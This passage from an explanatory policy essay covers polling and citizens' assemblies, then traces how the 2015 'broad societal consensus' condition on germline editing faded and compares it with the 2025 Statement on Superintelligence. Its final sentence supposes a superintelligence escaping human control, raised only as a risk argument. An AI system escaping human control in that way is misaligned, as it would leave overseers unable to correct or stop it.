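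Those polls were very close, and a large majority is harder to reverse. In a poll of 2,000 people with 64% support, it would take 560 added fake opponents to bring support down to 50%. But a fixed threshold is easy to cross when the result is near it. Adding 25 fake supporters to a poll of 1,000 people would raise support from 59% to 60%. Organisers can protect themselves by inviting people by post or in person, as Ireland did when recruiters went door to door, though this costs far more than an open online panel.

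#### Simulated respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. This works best when the model is given detailed information about a real person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an AI agent from each interview. The agents reproduced participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

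Performance is worse on a wider range of questions. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their "digital twins" in 19 studies. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than people's, which is a serious flaw for measuring consensus because a simulated public will tend to look more united than the real one.

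Simulations can still help organisers find confusing questions before a survey begins, but a simulated person can't consent to a risk. Agents that represent real participants with their agreement are different, because those participants can at least correct them.

### From recommendation to decision

Governments often ignore or weaken what assemblies recommend. France's president had promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without filter", but the government rejected 53% of them and modified another 37%, according to figures that Germann and colleagues cite. Luxembourg's government added five new measures to its climate plan, including the speed limits, but it raised the carbon tax only from €20 to €30 per tonne, when the assembly had proposed €200.

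No one seems to have made a comparable count of adopted recommendations for AI. Rose (2026) writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that many early efforts to involve the public were "easily siloed away from core governance". Rose, who worked on Meta's forums, is more hopeful about newer projects, such as a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish and a state programme called Engaged California, but gives no adoption figures. Colorado has meanwhile repealed and replaced the AI law that Stanford's participants discussed in 2025.

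Even an accurate count of adopted recommendations could mislead, because a company can report 90% uptake after adopting nine recommendations it had already planned and rejecting the one that would delay a product. It would be more informative to list the decisions that the public's advice changed, as Paulis and colleagues do for Luxembourg's five new measures.

A process becomes binding when someone with power commits to the result before knowing what it is. The weakest useful commitment is a duty to respond. Belgium's German-speaking region has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, and its parliament must debate an assembly's recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. British Columbia went further with a law that set the referendum's question, its date and the two thresholds for passing. Elected politicians may resist giving an assembly the final decision. Those interviewed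 in Northern Ireland opposed it but were more open to recommendations.

A referendum avoids Lafont's objection because everyone can vote. In Germann and colleagues' experiment, it also did the most to help the losing side accept the result. An assembly could draft the terms for lifting a prohibition on superintelligence, and the public could then vote on them. But whoever writes the referendum law also chooses the share of votes needed to pass. In British Columbia, observers widely saw the 60% rule as a concession to cabinet members who opposed reform, and the assembly's plan would have passed without it.

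## How “broad societal consensus” worked as a condition for human germline editing

In December 2015, a group of scientists and ethicists set a similar condition for editing the human germline, and what has happened since is the best available test of how such a condition works. Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so any child born as a result can pass the changes on. Doctors already edit other cells to treat sickle cell disease, but patients don't pass those changes on to their children.

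### The condition of December 2015

The gene-editing tool CRISPR had made heritable changes look feasible, and in 2015 researchers in Guangzhou reported using it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. The US academies of science and medicine, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences responded with a summit in Washington. Its 12-member organising committee ended the meeting with a statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015).

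The committee wrote that any clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" the safety and efficacy issues had been resolved and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". No proposed use met these criteria at the time, and the committee wanted the question "revisited on a regular basis".

The second condition applies to each proposed application, so a society could accept edits that prevent a fatal disease and still reject edits for height. The committee set no threshold for consensus, assigned nobody to judge whether it had been reached, and did not specify whose consensus counted. It acknowledged that each nation has authority over what happens within its borders, but noted that all nations share the human genome and that edited genes would not stay in one country. The committee asked the academies to create a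 permanent international forum that would include patients, people with disabilities, faith leaders and members of the public.

The committee spoke only for itself, as *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* points out, so its conditions bound no one. Many countries, however, already had laws on germline editing. *Human Genome Editing*, a 2019 essay by the philosopher Françoise Baylis in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 2014 survey of 39 countries, in which 25 had a legal ban and four more had a ban in guidelines. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty, prohibits heritable changes to the genome in the 29 countries that had ratified it when Baylis wrote. In the United States, Congress has for about a decade attached a rider to its spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos.

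### How the second condition faded

Fourteen months after the summit, a committee set up by the two US academies concluded that clinical trials of germline editing "should be permitted" for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. Baylis, who had served on the 2015 committee, called this an "about-face". According to *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (Baylis, 2017), the report also changed the question for the public from whether anyone should edit the germline to whether to allow enhancement as well as treatment.

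*Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* notes that this report and a 2018 report from Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics both still called for extensive public participation. But participation is much easier to provide than consensus, because organisers can hold a consultation and then proceed whatever people say. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* describes a related shift in opinion that the German Ethics Council noticed. Unknown risks had previously been a reason to forbid germline editing, but now people were willing to allow it once scientists had measured the risks properly.

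#### The edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Critics around the world accused him of violating an international consensus, and Baylis asked which one they meant. Some meant the bans many governments had passed, and others meant an agreement among scientists. Feng Zhang, who helped develop CRISPR, and David Baltimore, who chaired the 2015 summit, both cited the requirement for broad societal consensus.

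He Jiankui did not meet the requirement of broad societal consensus, since no society had agreed to what he did. Most of his critics agreed that nobody should make edited babies yet, but they disagreed about whether anyone ever should and what would make it acceptable.

The 2015 condition did not stop He Jiankui's experiment and was not the basis for his punishment. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The court also found that he and two colleagues had violated regulations and medical ethics. However, Townsend explains in *Human genome editing* (2020) that their actions were not illegal under China's civil or criminal law at the time, and that the conviction depended on their lack of medical licences.

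#### A pathway instead of a consensus

News of the twins broke just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), its organisers condemned the work as irresponsible but wrote that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. They listed criteria such as independent oversight, a compelling medical need and "attention to societal effects". They did not mention societal consensus, and predicted that public acceptability would vary between jurisdictions. Five of the 14 committee members had also been on the committee that set the condition in 2015.

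A few weeks later, the presidents of the two US academies and the Chinese academy published an editorial in *Science* that called for "broad scientific consensus" instead. They wanted a broad agreement that included society, but on the criteria for going ahead rather than on whether to go ahead. Baylis and Marcy Darnovsky, who runs a genetics advocacy group, objected in The Hastings Center's *Scientists Disagree About the Ethics and Governance of Human Germline Editing* that this gave the decision to whichever scientists agreed with the presidents.

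The societal consensus condition returned in March 2019 in a more limited form. Eric Lander, who directed a leading genetics institute, and other scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a temporary worldwide moratorium on heritable genome editing. Zhang and Baylis were among the signatories. Nations would "voluntarily commit" to conditions for ending the moratorium, as Progress Educational Trust's *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* reports. One condition was broad societal consensus "in the nation" that wanted to proceed.

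A national condition is easier to meet and fits the way countries make laws. But adopting one means abandoning the 2015 argument that edited genes cross borders, since a child edited legally in one country can grow up and have children in another. In *One Week Later*, the Center for Genetics and Society considered the moratorium the minimum necessary and expressed disappointment that those proposing it had not backed a legally binding prohibition.

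Later bodies asked for debate, which is a weaker condition than the consensus the 2015 committee had asked for, because a debate can leave a society as divided as it was at the start. An international commission concluded in 2020 that extensive societal debate should come before any use of germline editing, according to BioEdge's *CRISPR-edited embryos should not be used. Not for the moment, that is*. The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, wrote that neither the safety evidence nor the "societal discussion and policy debate" was complete.

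### Companies and the condition in 2025 and 2026

Several startups have now taken up embryo editing. Manhattan Project, later called Manhattan Genomics, was the first to announce that it wanted to create gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). It closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. Sharma reports in *This startup wants to edit embryos* that a third company, Preventive, has backing from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

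These companies may be able to avoid national bans by working abroad. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes reports that Preventive was considering experiments outside the United States, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry of the company Nucleostream raised the idea of implanting edited embryos abroad and said that a well-funded team could probably do it in 12 to 24 months. Origin Genomics, by contrast, has promised to work only in the United States and within its laws. According to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026), it hopes to prove that the benefits of its technology outweigh the risks. Such proof would address the first condition set in 2015 but not the second, broad societal consensus.

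Opponents of embryo editing have not consistently asked for the second condition, societal consensus. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and two other organisations in the field called for a ten-year moratorium, partly because of the "absence of global ethical consensus" (ISCT, 2025). The three groups reaffirmed their position that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). They wanted the moratorium to last until there was robust governance, a compelling medical justification and proof of safety over several generations, but did not list consensus as a condition. In August 2026, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argued for a moratorium until "society reaches a consensus on its use".

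Meanwhile the science has improved. In June 2026 researchers at Columbia University reported editing embryos with base editing, a more precise technique than the original CRISPR. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* explains that most of the embryos were still mosaics, meaning their cells did not all have the same DNA. The 2015 statement allowed such laboratory work as long as nobody used the embryos to start a pregnancy. But Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, thinks the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" that had limited such work in American universities.

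### Whether such a consensus is possible

R. Alta Charo, a lawyer who co-chaired the 2017 report and helped organise the 2018 summit, thinks a global consensus is "simply impossible". Charo complains that people who demanded a moratorium until society agreed never said what agreement would look like, and asks whether they would calculate it by majority, polling or voting.

The bioethicist Carolyn Riley Chapman gives more detailed reasons for doubt in The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don’t Expect ‘Broad Societal Consensus’*. Some people object to any procedure that discards embryos because they believe an embryo has the moral status of a person. Others fear that society will become less willing to accommodate people with disabilities. Even those who accept editing for serious diseases may disagree about which diseases are serious, such as whether a raised risk of cancer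 in adulthood qualifies. Chapman still wants everyone to have a chance to give their views, but expects investors, governments, scientists and well-organised wealthy groups to have the most control over what happens.

Baylis replies that the process matters most in consensus. People work towards a decision together, instead of a small group deciding while everyone else tries to be heard. Consensus in this sense is neither unanimity nor majority rule. Baylis looks to communities that already decide this way. Quakers can make a decision without every member fully agreeing, as long as they sense that the group as a whole is called in one direction. In a Navajo practice, people discuss an issue until everyone agrees or the opponents no longer think it worthwhile to press their view.

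These examples are hard to extend to a country, let alone the world. Quakers choose to belong to the same community and can meet in one room. The Navajo rule can also be met when opponents stop arguing without changing their minds, which the IETF's engineers would call capitulation.

Baylis's comment on Chapman's essay offers two examples from biology, the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory and the prohibition on cloning people. They are good evidence that very different societies can agree on limits. But the 2015 condition requires agreement to remove a limit, which is harder because people who oppose any editing would have to accept its removal. The 14-day rule also looks partly like a compromise, since it allows research that some people think is always wrong.

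Baylis thinks scientists may also dislike the condition because it would make them share authority with the public. That could explain why the academy presidents preferred scientific consensus, but it doesn't answer Charo's question about measurement. Not all the doubters are gene-editing researchers. The bioethicist Carolyn Neuhaus, who attended the first two summits, argues in The Hastings Center's *Should We Edit the Human Germline?* (2018) that the world needs a compromise on rules for scientists, which people can reach without agreeing on the moral basis for those rules. Neuhaus also warns that public engagement designed to win acceptance is advertising.

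### Attempts to find out what people think

Supporters of embryo editing have cited polls as evidence that the public already agrees with them. Berry showed the Berkeley meeting a 2020 Pew survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth. Armstrong posted similar results when he announced that he wanted to invest in the field.

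In the same survey, however, most people in 16 of the 20 countries considered scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, and in three more this was the most common answer. Doctors probably could not develop the treatments without that research. A company and an opponent could cite different questions from the survey to support opposite claims about whether consensus exists.

The Netherlands seems to have made the largest effort to go beyond polls. Organisers there held 27 public dialogues on germline editing between 2019 and 2021. A second round began in 2022 and aims to include people these projects usually miss, such as those with disabilities or low trust in science. Facilitators first ask "what if" questions about how editing might change participants' lives, then ask whether or how anyone should use it. Geuverink, Houtman and colleagues (2024) explain in *The need to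 set explicit goals for human germline gene editing* that the project does not try to reach consensus. Its organisers want people to "agree and disagree more precisely", which is close to what Dryzek and Niemeyer call meta-consensus.

Politicians can learn from the Dutch dialogues which values are at stake, but the dialogues can't show that the 2015 condition has been met, even in one country. In a 2020 article in *Science*, Dryzek, Niemeyer and others proposed a global citizens' deliberation on genome editing, but it does not seem to have produced a usable verdict.

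### Who may declare that consensus exists

Baylis accepts that someone will eventually have to present and defend the claim that society has reached consensus. None of the obvious candidates is well placed to do this. The academies have scientific authority, but their leaders had already replaced the consensus condition with one that scientists could meet on their own. Companies would profit from the announcement. A parliament could speak only for its own country, not for everyone who shares the human genome.

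It is far easier to show that consensus is missing than that it exists, because one large group that objects is enough to disprove it, and a supporter has to show that no such group exists anywhere relevant. Without an agreed judge of whether consensus exists, the condition works in practice as a reason to wait. That suits people who want a permanent ban, and it may be why others wanted to drop the condition.

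In the United States, the decision has stayed with Congress. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, thinks the spending rider has "held a line" and bought time for discussion. But Congress can renew or remove the rider without measuring public agreement. Manhattan Genomics was lobbying to revise the rider before the company closed.

### The Statement on Superintelligence compared

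The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence has the same basic design. A dash in the table marks a term that the text leaves open.

| Term | Germline editing (2015) | Superintelligence (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety condition | Safety and efficacy issues resolved | "Broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable |
| Public condition | "Broad societal consensus" | "Strong public buy-in" |
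| What the public must accept | The proposed application | — |
| Threshold | — | — |
| Who declares the condition met | — | — |
| Whose public | Unclear; "the nation" in the 2019 moratorium call | — |
| Review | On a regular basis | — |
| Law at the time | Bans in many countries | No prohibition |

In the Statement on Superintelligence, the word "consensus" has moved from the public condition to the scientific one. The academy presidents made a similar change in 2018, but they dropped the public's decision on whether to proceed, whereas the Statement keeps a separate public condition.

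The germline case suggests that a consensus condition for building superintelligence could also fade. The requirement for societal consensus on germline editing lapsed without being repealed, because other committees left it out of new documents and nobody had the authority to insist on it. A future summit on AI safety could likewise publish criteria for development that mention tests, oversight and "attention to societal effects" but not consensus, and governments might well treat the newer document as the current standard. A law would be harder to replace, particularly if it specified what question to ask the public, how much agreement was required and who would judge whether it had been reached.

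The Statement on Superintelligence's condition of public agreement could also become national, as the germline condition did in 2019. If each country needed only its own public's agreement, the first country whose public agreed would in effect decide for the rest.

### Where the comparison fails

Safety concerns have held back germline editing throughout, so nobody knows whether the requirement for broad societal consensus could have done so alone. That requirement would be tested if scientists agreed that editing was safe while a large part of the public still objected, which has not happened in eleven years. A similar test could come much sooner for AI, because the technology changes a great deal within a single year.

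The two cases also began under different laws. Germline editing was already illegal in many countries when the 2015 committee met, so doctors and companies there had to wait during the debate. No prohibition on superintelligence is in force, so AI companies can keep working on it while the debate continues.

Waiting has also deprived very few people of a benefit from germline editing, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which Undark cites, estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to couples who would almost certainly pass a disorder to every embryo. There are probably more such couples elsewhere, perhaps thousands in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease. But far more people hope to benefit from advanced AI, and companies have invested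 much more in it, so there would be more pressure to drop an inconvenient condition.

AI should be easier to control than germline editing in one respect, because inspectors would have far fewer places to watch than if they had to monitor every fertility clinic in the world. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and they need huge data centres that are difficult to hide. By contrast, Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded Preventive, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, and He Jiankui had only two co-defendants. The difference may shrink if the cost of building superintelligence falls every year, as OpenAI predicted in 2023.

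Finally, the world could survive one violation of the germline condition. He Jiankui's experiment put the children at risk, but any harmful edits could spread only over generations, so the authorities had time to investigate, prosecute him and tighten the law. If a company built a superintelligence that escaped human control, the authorities might have no chance to respond.
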